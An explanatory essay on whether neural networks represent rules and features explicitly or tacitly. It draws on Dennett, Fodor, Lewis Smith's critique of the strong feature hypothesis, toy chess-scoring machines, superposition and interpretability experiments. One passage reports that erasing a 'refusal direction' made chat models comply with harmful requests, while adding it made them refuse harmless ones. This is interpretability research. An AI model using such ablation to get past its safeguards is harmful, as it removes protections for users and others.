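# Explicit and tacit representation in neural networks: must a network's computation be secretly explicit?

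## What the question is and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Nobody writes the rules of the task into it, but a trained network may still play good chess or write grammatical Arabic, and its behaviour then fits rules that a person could state. This could happen in two ways. The network may contain a statement of the rule that other parts of it use, in which case philosophers say that it represents the rule explicitly. Or it may contain no such statement and simply have a structure that makes it act as the rule requires, in which case they say that it represents the rule tacitly.

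Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) at Google DeepMind, used chess to pose the question in 2024. A reader of his essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* had asked whether a mathematical measure of how hard a task is to learn could define the difference between explicit and tacit. Smith doubted it, because the difference lies in how a system does a task, and very different systems can do the same task. For example, a program can rank the moves in a chess position by computing a rule or heuristic from the board, by searching through possible continuations, or by using a neural network. Smith called the rule explicit and the search "maybe" more tacit, and he thought the network's case was unclear. Strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis (roughly, the claim that networks encode things as directions in their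 internal numbers) seemed to him to assume that the network must be "secretly" explicit, meaning that it contains a rule in numerical form even though nobody wrote one into it. He wasn't sure that this had to be so.

### How a network computes

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations for that input. In a chess network, the first list might hold a 1 or a 0 for each combination of piece and square, and the last might hold a score for each move. A policy network is a chess network that turns those scores into a probability for each legal move, without searching ahead.

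Inside a layer the basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. With one common choice of function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −4. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, and the neuron puts out 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −3, which the nonlinearity turns into 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single weighted sum can. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each input. This is also true of language models, although they have an additional mechanism for moving information between words.

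A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the activations at one place in the network. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ the list of weights, the sum is the single number $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. A neuron computes the same kind of sum before its nonlinearity, so later neurons can easily read a direction. Any layer has infinitely many directions, and most of them have no particular meaning.

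Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a step of the computation.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three kinds of representation in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983, later reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance*). He thought cognitive science had concentrated on explicit representation because that is the kind programmers work with. Spitzer (2016) sets out Dennett's definitions in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*.

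A system represents something explicitly when it physically stores an item that stands for that thing, and can interpret and use the item. Spitzer's example is the written word "cat". One of Smith's examples, a spreadsheet cell, shows interpretation and use more clearly. The cell holds a price, and a formula in another cell fetches it and multiplies it by a quantity.

A system represents something implicitly when the thing follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. If it stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the matter of Eeyore's ears has never come up. The definition only asks that the conclusion follow. Whether the system could actually derive it is a separate matter, and with a long enough chain of inference it may well fail to. (Writers on neural networks often say "implicit" where Dennett would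 say "tacit". The two are worth keeping apart, since implicit representation needs explicit contents to follow from and tacit representation doesn't.)

Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. Its engineers designed the circuitry so that its answers conform to the laws of arithmetic, but it doesn't store those laws or look up entries such as "2 + 2 = 4". If the engineers had given it a table of sums instead, it would display the same answers, but each entry in the table would be an explicit representation.

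According to Dennett, the calculator represents arithmetic tacitly, but it explicitly represents the question, the answer, and "a variety of interim results." So we need to specify what a calculator or a network is supposed to represent before asking whether it does so explicitly or tacitly.

The circuitry and the table are both physically present, but the calculator uses them differently. According to Spitzer, it uses the table's entries as representations, whereas the circuitry is what enables it to add at all, and the calculator does not consult it. Some philosophers would rather not call the circuitry a representation. Spitzer defends the word using Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. She argues that the circuitry carries information about how to add, and that the calculator's designers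 gave it that function. The label matters little here, because someone who reserves "representation" for the explicit kind can still ask whether a network can work without explicit representations.

*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) helps clear up some misleading associations of the word "explicit". A representation can be explicit without being conscious or reportable, although in psychology "explicit knowledge" often means knowledge that a person can report or is conscious of. Most of what the visual system processes never reaches consciousness, but the brain can still represent it explicitly. Explicit representation also doesn't require a separate place for each content. Steiner distinguishes local storage, where each content has its own vehicle, from distributed storage, where a pattern across many units carries the content, and superpositional storage, where the same units carry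 several contents at once. He warns against equating explicit representation with any of these. A direction that runs across a thousand neurons can therefore still be an explicit representation.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists in operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain, set a stricter standard. He counted a content as explicit only if the syntactic features of a symbol encode it, and a direction would probably not pass. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner set a looser standard, requiring only an internal state whose function is to indicate the content. Steiner objects that this may be too loose, since a network's connection weights might also qualify. If we also require that some other part of the system read the state as standing for its content, directions can still qualify but the calculator's circuitry does not. The dispute about networks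 needs this sense of "explicit", which is close to the one Smith relies on when he counts directions that stand for features as explicit representations.

### The linear representation hypothesis and its tools

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than its current name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the lists of numbers a language model assigned to words, the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as though one direction encoded gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution that one well-known set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on analogies of this type but under 30% on a larger test. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularized the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. According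 to the survey, five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 had by December 2025.

In this literature, "feature" sometimes means a property, such as being written in Arabic, and sometimes the direction that encodes the property. Smith calls the direction an "atom" to keep the two apart. He also distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that fit its usual statement. On the weak version, networks represent "some or many" of the features they use as directions, and on the strong version they represent "all (or the vast majority of)" them this way. He regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as much more speculative, and finding many more examples of directions does little to establish the strong one.

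Lee and colleagues shorten his wording to "some" and "all", which makes the strong version easier to refute. They cite, for instance, networks that represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. One such case refutes a claim about all features but not a claim about the vast majority, which is hard to test without a way to count features. The claim Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis goes further than either wording by adding that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand.

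In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still gets the right pair but at half strength. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions with far smaller overlaps, and the scheme works well as long as few features are present at a time.

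A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe looks for a direction in the activations that predicts the property. The result can depend heavily on how the researchers describe the property. Lee and colleagues describe a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When Neel Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Because a probe is separate from the network, high accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

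An intervention tests whether a network uses a representation. The researcher changes an internal state, for example by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations, and observes the output. If the output changes as it should given the direction's supposed meaning, that is evidence that later parts of the network use it with that meaning.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without anyone naming the properties beforehand. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list,

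$$h \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m,$$

where $m$ may be much larger than the number of activations and almost all of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in one case with a list of 34 million directions, and found one that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up made the model write about the bridge, so here the search and an intervention agreed.

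### State, rule, reason and choice

Suppose a policy network gives a knight move a higher probability than a pawn move, and the knight move is in fact better. At least four things might be explicit inside the network.

The state of the board is which piece stands where and whose turn it is. Smith himself would be somewhat surprised if a chess-playing system did not represent this state explicitly. The Othello result is evidence about this kind of state.

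The network also applies a rule to the board. This may be a rule of the game, such as how knights move, or a rule of good play, such as putting rooks on open files. The network might contain a state that stands for the rule and that other parts use when it is relevant, or it might have circuits that together produce legal knight moves without any such state. Finding the board in the activations does not show which of these is true. According to Steiner, even the classical tradition of Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn required a system to represent explicitly only the objects it computes on, and not every rule, since at some point the machine must just run.

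The reason for the choice is whatever made the network prefer the knight move in this position, for instance that it attacks the king and the queen at once. Unlike a rule, which covers many positions, the reason applies only to this one. The network can also represent the two differently. One layer might have a direction that encodes "this move forks king and queen", and a later layer might simply have a large positive weight on that direction. The reason would then be explicit, because the later layer reads it, while the general rule that forks are good would be tacit, like the calculator's arithmetic.

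The last item is the choice itself. In a policy network the choice is always explicit, though trivially, because the probability of the knight move is a number in the final layer that the program playing the move has to read. Smith makes the corresponding point about AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search. It presumably has a variable somewhere for preferring one move to the other, but that variable represents the decision and not the reasons behind it. Experiments can confuse the two, since a probe that predicts the network's move from a late layer may have found only the choice, a step or two before it reaches the output.

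## Four machines that rank the same chess moves

Chess players often count material by giving a pawn 1 point, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Suppose a player is choosing between three moves. Move A takes a defended pawn with the queen, so the opponent can take the queen in return. Move B takes an undefended knight with a bishop. Move C is a quiet pawn move to a safe square. No other captures are possible, either now or in the opponent's reply. On material alone, B is the best move because it wins a knight for nothing, and A is the worst because it gives up a queen for a pawn.

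The four machines below all score A at −8, B at 3 and C at 0. They are much too simple to play chess, but we can write down everything that happens inside them.

### A rule and a search

Machine 1 applies the rule

$$\text{score} = c - v \cdot a,$$

where $c$ is the value of the captured piece, $v$ is the value of the piece that moves, and $a$ is 1 if the opponent can take that piece on its new square and 0 if not. Move A gets 1 − 9 × 1 = −8, move B gets 3 − 3 × 0 = 3, and move C gets 0 − 1 × 0 = 0.

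While machine 1 runs, its memory holds $c$, $v$, $a$ and the product $v \cdot a$, which it computes before subtracting. The product is the material at risk, which is 9 for move A and 0 for the other two. Because the subtraction step uses this number as the amount to subtract, machine 1 represents the material at risk explicitly. Someone who inspected the memory could point to the 9 as the reason for A's low score.

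It's less obvious that machine 1 represents the rule. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, distinguished representing a rule from executing it. His example is a chess program with an instruction to bring the queen out early. The program represents where the pieces are and that it is early in the game, but it only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band, in his comparison, stretches when someone pulls it. If the program runs on a general-purpose computer, a file somewhere contains the instruction, but the computer's interpreter reads that file, and the chess program has no access to it. By this standard, machine 1 explicitly represents the quantities in its rule. It would explicitly represent the rule as well only if it stored the formula in memory as data and another part of the machine looked it up.

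Machine 2 has no such formula. It makes each move on an internal copy of the board, tries every legal reply, counts the material it has gained or lost after each one, and keeps the lowest count. After move A, most replies leave it a pawn up, for a count of 1, but the reply that takes the queen leaves the count at −8, so it keeps −8. After B, the opponent can't capture anything, and every reply leaves the count at 3. After C, every reply leaves the count at 0.

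Machine 2 holds the positions it tries, the count for each, and the worst count so far. It never computes $v \cdot a$, and nothing in it marks the queen as being in danger. A reader of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* wondered whether anyone could construct a toy model that represents something only tacitly. Machine 2 represents the material at risk that way. But it does hold the reply that refutes move A, at least briefly. If it saved that reply next to the score, we could read off that A is bad because the opponent then takes the queen. This is a reason to keep the "maybe" in Smith's remark that search is more tacit than a rule.

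Some of machine 2's information lies only in how far its program has got. Cummins describes a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. By then, it has the information that the power supply works, even if nothing in its memory stands for that fact. Similarly, when machine 2 finishes with move A and starts on move B, it has the information that no reply to A is worse than −8. The stored number is just −8, and the program's move to B carries the information that no reply is worse.

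Machines 1 and 2 agree here only because there are no other captures. If move C had exposed a rook to attack, machine 2 would have given it −5, while machine 1, which looks only at the piece that moved, would still have given it 0.

### Two small networks

Machine 3 is a neural network with a single hidden unit. It receives the same three numbers as machine 1, and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v - 10(1-a)\big), \qquad \text{output} = c - h.$$

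ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function described earlier that replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression inside it equals $v + 10a - 10$, so this is an ordinary neuron with weights of 1 and 10 and a constant of −10. If the opponent can take the piece, $a$ is 1, the tens cancel, and $h$ equals $v$. If not, $a$ is 0, and $v - 10$ is negative because no piece is worth more than 9, so $h$ is 0. The unit therefore gets the same result as machine 1's multiplication without multiplying its inputs together.

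Machine 4 has a separate hidden unit for each piece value. Instead of $v$ it receives four inputs, $o_1$, $o_3$, $o_5$ and $o_9$, of which the one that matches the moved piece is 1 and the rest are 0. It computes

$$d_v = \mathrm{ReLU}(o_v + a - 1), \qquad \text{output} = c - (d_1 + 3d_3 + 5d_5 + 9d_9).$$

Each hidden unit is 1 only if the moved piece has that unit's value and the opponent can take it. For move A, $d_9$ is the ReLU of 1 + 1 − 1, which is 1, and each of the other three units is the ReLU of 0 + 1 − 1, which is 0. For moves B and C, $a$ is 0, so all four units are 0.

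| Move | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes defended pawn | 1 − 9 × 1 = −8 | worst of 1 and −8 is −8 | h = 9, output 1 − 9 = −8 | d₉ = 1, output 1 − 9 = −8 |
| B: bishop takes undefended knight | 3 − 3 × 0 = 3 | always 3 | h = 0, output 3 | all units 0, output 3 |
| C: quiet pawn move | 0 − 1 × 0 = 0 | always 0 | h = 0, output 0 | all units 0, output 0 |

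Machines 1, 3 and 4 agree on more than these moves. The captured piece has five possible values (counting zero for no capture), the moved piece has four and $a$ has two. The three machines give the same score for all 40 combinations.

In machine 3, the hidden unit $h$ equals the material at risk, and it feeds into the output with a weight of −1. So machine 3 represents this quantity explicitly, as machine 1 does. The rule for subtracting the value of an endangered piece is in the weights, and no activation represents that rule.

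Machine 4 has a unit for an endangered queen, another for an endangered rook, and so on, but no unit for material at risk in general. The queen's value is explicit in machine 3, where it arrives as an activation, $v = 9$, but tacit in machine 4, where no hidden activation is ever 9 and the value exists only as the weight between $d_9$ and the output.

Even so, we can find the material at risk in machine 4. The weighted sum of its four hidden units, with weights 1, 3, 5 and 9, equals machine 3's $h$ for every possible move. This sum is a direction in the sense defined earlier, so a linear probe for material at risk would be perfectly accurate in both networks.

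I think machine 4 represents the material at risk explicitly under the definition, since the output subtracts exactly this sum and an explicit representation may be spread over several units. But the definition is easy to satisfy in this way, because whenever a network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, the output weights define a direction in that layer that the output uses. Finding that direction tells us what the output uses, but very little about how the earlier part of the network computed it.

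### Switching parts off

To see how the two networks differ, suppose we force $h$ to zero in machine 3 and, separately, force $d_9$ to zero in machine 4.

| Move | Both networks intact | Machine 3 without h | Machine 4 without d₉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: queen takes defended pawn | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| B: bishop takes undefended knight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: quiet pawn move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook takes defended pawn | −4 | 1 | −4 |
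| Knight takes defended pawn | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The damaged networks still rank the original three moves the same way. Both still put B first, but they now prefer the queen's blunder to the quiet pawn move. They differ on the rook and knight moves, because machine 3 without $h$ ignores the danger to every piece, while machine 4 without $d_9$ ignores the danger to the queen but still scores the other pieces correctly. This comparison is a small instance of the common-cause test, which checks whether one internal factor produces the behaviour in all the cases a rule covers, or a separate factor in each.

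The result depends on what we switch off. Suppose that in machine 4, instead of switching off individual units, we erase the direction for material at risk by adjusting the four activations until their weighted sum is zero. The output is then just $c$, so the queen, rook and knight captures all score 1, as in machine 3 without $h$. The four units detect danger separately, and this experiment removes their combined contribution where it enters the output. Someone who ran only this experiment might wrongly conclude that a single mechanism detects danger for every piece.

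Machine 2 can fail on every endangered piece too. If we stop it from trying replies that capture something, it scores all three of those captures at 1, although it never had a state that stood for material at risk. A failure that affects every endangered piece is therefore evidence of a shared cause, but that cause need not be an explicit representation.

We can sometimes tell the machines apart without opening them, by giving them unusual inputs. Suppose a new piece is worth 12. If it makes a quiet move to a safe square, machine 1 correctly gives 0, but machine 3 gives −2, because 12 − 10 is positive and the unit no longer switches off. If it moves to a square where the opponent can take it, machine 3 correctly gives −12, but machine 4 gives 0, because it has no input for a piece of this value. Such tests only rule out particular designs, though. Changing the 10 in machine 3 to 20 and adding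 a fifth input and unit to machine 4 would fix both machines, and their scores would match again.

All four machines rank A, B and C the same way but represent different things explicitly in doing so. "Explicit" and "tacit" therefore describe how a machine performs a task rather than the task itself. This is why Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had to look inside a real chess network to investigate whether it looks ahead or relies on a collection of simple heuristics.

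### Why difficulty of learning is a different matter

The reader whose question prompted Smith's chess example had proposed a measure called the statistical query dimension. It comes from a theory of learning in which the learner never sees individual examples and can only request averages over them, such as how often the answer is "yes" when the first input is 1. Each average comes with a small error. The theory is relevant to neural networks because training typically adjusts the weights using averages over many examples. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) counts all known variants of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, among the algorithms the theory covers.

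The definition, as given by Feldman, in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, starts from a class $C$ of functions that answer 1 or −1, and a distribution $D$ that says how often each input occurs. The dimension is the largest number $d$ for which the class contains $d$ functions $f_1, \dots, f_d$ such that every pair satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f_i(x)\,f_j(x)]\,\big| \le \frac{1}{d}.$$

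The expression on the left measures how strongly two functions correlate. A large dimension means that the class contains many almost uncorrelated functions, so an average that helps identify one of them helps little in identifying the others.

The reader's best example was parity. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s among certain bits of the input is odd, and the learner has to find out which bits count. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ possible selections, and if all inputs are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half the inputs. Their correlation is zero, so the dimension is $2^n$, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. Michael Kearns, who introduced the statistical query model, proved that learning parity in that model takes exponentially many queries. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) treats parity as an extreme case in its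 account of where neural network training fails.

The reader suspected a link with tacit representation. Perhaps we sometimes can't compress part of a system into a feature because that part depends on aggregating information from all over the network, much as parity depends on many inputs at once. Smith wasn't sure he had understood the proposal, but he thought it compared "apples to oranges", since the dimension measures the task and not the implementation.

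Feldman's definition supports him because it refers to a class of functions and a distribution of inputs, but not to the machine that computes the functions. We could turn the chess example into a yes-or-no task by asking whether one move scores higher than another. The dimension would then be the same for all four machines, whatever class of functions we placed the task in, so we couldn't use it to determine which of them explicitly represents the material at risk.

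Parity itself shows the same thing. Once we know which bits count, a program can go through them one at a time and keep a single stored bit, which it flips whenever it meets a 1. That bit explicitly represents the parity so far, and the next step reads it. The program aggregates all the relevant inputs without needing a view of everything at once. For three bits, a small network can instead add them up to get $s$ and compute

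$$s - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2),$$

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as $s$ goes from 0 to 3. Here no hidden unit holds a running parity, and the answer appears only at the output. The two implementations differ in what they represent explicitly, but the task is equally hard to learn in either case.

A function can also be very hard to learn and still have a compact implementation. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* describes a family of functions that any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn, even though a network with one small hidden layer can compute each of them.

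Learning difficulty could still influence which implementation a network ends up with. Training might produce machine 4's separate units more easily than machine 3's single one, or the other way round. Knowing which is easier would help researchers predict what they will find inside a trained network, but they would still have to look at the network to check.

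## The case that networks compute with explicit features

This view has an ancestor in the philosophy of mind. Jerry Fodor held that there is no computation without representation, so a system that computes must have internal states that stand for what the computation is about. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that in humans these states form a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the best psychological theories already assumed such a language, which gave us good reason to think it exists. In an example from Lancaster University notes, a person who believes that the cat is on the mat has a physical brain state with one part for "cat", another for "mat", and so on.

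Fodor also held that a belief can cause someone to act only if some internal state explicitly represents what she believes. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes a 1987 version of this principle, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Fodor accepted that we credit people with many beliefs that no internal state represents, but he thought such beliefs couldn't explain what people do. He also denied that the planets know Kepler's laws, because although they move as the laws require, no state that represents the laws helps move them.

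Researchers who look for features in neural networks can require a causal state without requiring a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks and classical models of the mind both have representations, but that only classical models are committed to representations with a combinatorial structure, as sentences have. A sum of directions doesn't have that structure by itself. If a network simply added up one direction each for "cat", "on" and "mat", it would get the same total for a cat on a mat as for a mat on a cat. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the success of feature vectors incomplete until we understand how, or whether, networks combine them to represent such relationships. The claim that networks compute with explicit features is therefore weaker than Fodor's, because it requires variables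 with values but not sentences.

### Why a direction is easy to read

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the activations are a sum of the form

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_1$ is how strongly the first feature is present, and $W_1$ is the direction that encodes it. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a chess position contains a fork. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

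The main argument for expecting this format is that the next layer can read it cheaply. Suppose each direction has length 1, and a neuron in the next layer uses the numbers in $W_1$ as its weights. Before its nonlinearity, it computes

$$W_1 \cdot h = x_1 + x_2\,(W_2 \cdot W_1) + x_3\,(W_3 \cdot W_1) + \dots$$

If the directions are perpendicular, every term after the first is zero, and the neuron recovers the strength of the first feature in one step.

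A network could also represent a feature in a format that isn't linear. For example, the feature might be present when two activations have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "present" while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "absent". A neuron that reads them computes $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$ before its nonlinearity. Its two results for "present" add up to $2b$, and so do its two results for "absent", so it can't give a positive number for both "present" cases and zero or less for both "absent" ones, whatever its weights are. The network would need an extra layer to decode the feature before using it. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network could do this, but they expect such formats to be inefficient in general. They add that a neuron which matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear feature, because its response grows as the match improves.

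If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a network would soon run out of them. Superposition lets it store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

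The features in the pentagon interfere much as three directions in a plane do, and a nonlinearity can again filter out the interference as long as few features are present at once. But neighbouring directions now overlap positively, by about 0.31, so each neuron that reads a feature also needs a negative constant, which weakens the feature somewhat.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can carry out some computation on features in superposition, such as taking absolute values. They suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every feature has its own neuron, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks.

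Two years later Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had combined two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the activations for two features add up when both are present, and the activations for one feature scale up when it is more intense. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper. A circle that encodes the days of the week can satisfy it, because each point on the circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so a probe can still find Tuesday. If features failed to add and scale, researchers would be "back to the drawing board". He wasn't at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

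### Reuse, and where the rules are

Reading information with little computation matters most when many parts of the network use the same information. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running list of activations called the residual stream. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* describes this stream as where the model stores information for later use. The layers also read from it.

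Suppose a chess network has to compute whether its king is in check, because nearly everything it computes about its possible moves depends on this. Suppose also that the calculation takes 50 neurons and that 20 later neurons use the result. Repeating the calculation separately for each of the 20 would take 1,000 neurons, whereas the network could do it once with 50 and write the result along one direction, which each later neuron could read with suitable weights. Sharing the calculation also helps training, because any improvement to it benefits every neuron that uses the result. All these neurons must be able to use the format in which the result is written, and a direction is the simplest candidate.

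If features can be added together, the network also doesn't need to store every combination separately. Smith's example is a model that handles three shapes in three colours. It needs nine features if each combination has its own, but six if colour and shape are separate. In chess, one feature for each of the twelve kinds of piece (six for each side) on each of the 64 squares makes 768 features, which are enough to describe any arrangement of pieces on the board.

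The reuse argument explains why a network would build a common variable for a quantity that many later steps need, but it gives little reason to expect one for a quantity that only one step uses. In the chess example with four machines, only the output needed the material at risk, and machine 4's separate units for an endangered queen, rook and so on were sufficient. The argument therefore makes it likely that directions represent much of the information a network uses, but it doesn't make it likely that they represent all of it.

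The view that networks compute with explicit features does not require a feature for every rule, though a common objection assumes that it does. Smith points out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that a network needs no feature for the rule for how knights move, and someone who believes in explicit features can agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for circuits to a 2020 programme that described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. On that description, the features are the variables, and the weights that connect them contain the rules. Machine 3, for example, had an activation for the material at risk and a weight of −1 that subtracted it. Another activation that stood for "subtract" would have added nothing. Fodor seems to have thought the same about programs. According to Chandler,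 he thought the chess program that brings its queen out early had procedural knowledge, much as Cummins did.

This reply makes the view more plausible, but accepting it means granting that many rules are tacit in Dennett's sense. The view still predicts that the things the rules operate on are explicit, like the fork that was the network's reason for the knight move.

### Four separate commitments

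Smith's strong feature hypothesis combines at least four claims, which we can call format, coverage, meaning and sufficiency. One can accept some of them without accepting the others.

Format is the claim that the features a network uses are directions. Elhage and colleagues state it openly and expect it to hold widely, and Olah refines it in his notes. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that this claim holds for some features.

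Coverage is the claim that a network represents everything it uses in this format. *DL models are secretly linear* (2023) comes very close to asserting it when it describes networks as "(almost) completely secretly linear inside". *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) presents counterexamples, and says the linear representation hypothesis has historically been a claim about all representations in pretrained language models.

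Olah implies something like coverage in another 2024 note. His team had found 13 million features in a version of Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, of which there are presumably at least a hundred per neighbourhood. Olah inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features still to find, or more than a billion. The inference works only if a model needs a feature for each thing it knows about. Smith objects to this assumption because the model might produce some of its answers without such a feature.

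Meaning is the claim that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand. Elhage and colleagues lean towards it when they say that we can describe representations in terms of "independently understandable features". But they decline to define features by human concepts, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might use a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Smith thinks researchers commit to the claim more strongly when they rate features by whether a person can interpret the texts that activate them. His counterexample is a variable that counts how many times some internal procedure repeats. Such a variable could have its own direction and still correspond to nothing in the input or output.

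Sufficiency is the claim that a full list of features explains what the network does. The hope of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depends on this claim, and Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* identifies such a list as the goal of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Smith thinks sufficiency follows from coverage and meaning together. But a list of variables doesn't show how the network computes one from another, so proponents who think the rules are in the weights should want to know the connections too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features are the basic units of computation, but add that identifying them isn't enough without knowing how they interact.

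Smith was unsure whether anyone strongly held the whole package, since many researchers probably had more nuanced views. But his impression was that it was "not a strawman", and he thought several research plans made sense only if it was true. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that the view had been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but had since become much less so, and by then he thought it was simply wrong.

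### Changing features and watching the output

The best evidence comes from interventions, because they test the causal role that Fodor demanded. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that later layers use that direction, and that its effect on them roughly matches its meaning. In 2024, Andy Arditi, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of several chat models. Erasing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Smith cites both experiments as examples of directions whose effects seem quite robust.

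One of Smith's readers and some collaborators tested how well a large range of concepts could steer a model's behaviour. Many did not steer it well, which the reader took as some evidence that the model didn't represent those concepts linearly. Successful steering therefore supports the claim that a model represents those particular concepts linearly, but it can't establish that the model represents all concepts that way.

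In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues studied connected features rather than single ones. They used sparse autoencoders to find features throughout a language model, estimated how much each one affected a given output, and kept the few that mattered, along with the links between them. In one test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then switched off the features in its circuit that seemed to a person to be about gender. The classifier became much better at recognising profession in biographies where gender no longer predicted it. This supports the meaning commitment for these features as well as the format commitment, because the researchers chose what to remove by its apparent meaning and got the effect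 they expected.

Lindsey and colleagues applied a related method to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for part of the model that approximates the original part using 30 million features. For a particular prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing how the active features promote or suppress one another and the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing features in that model.

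For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct shortcut operated alongside this route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had an intermediate variable for the state, and later steps used the new value when the researchers changed it.

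Their work on addition found the same variable serving several tasks, as the reuse argument predicts. To add 36 and 59, the model used one feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This feature promoted another for a sum ending in 5, while a separate pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. The rule that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 was in the connections between features. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

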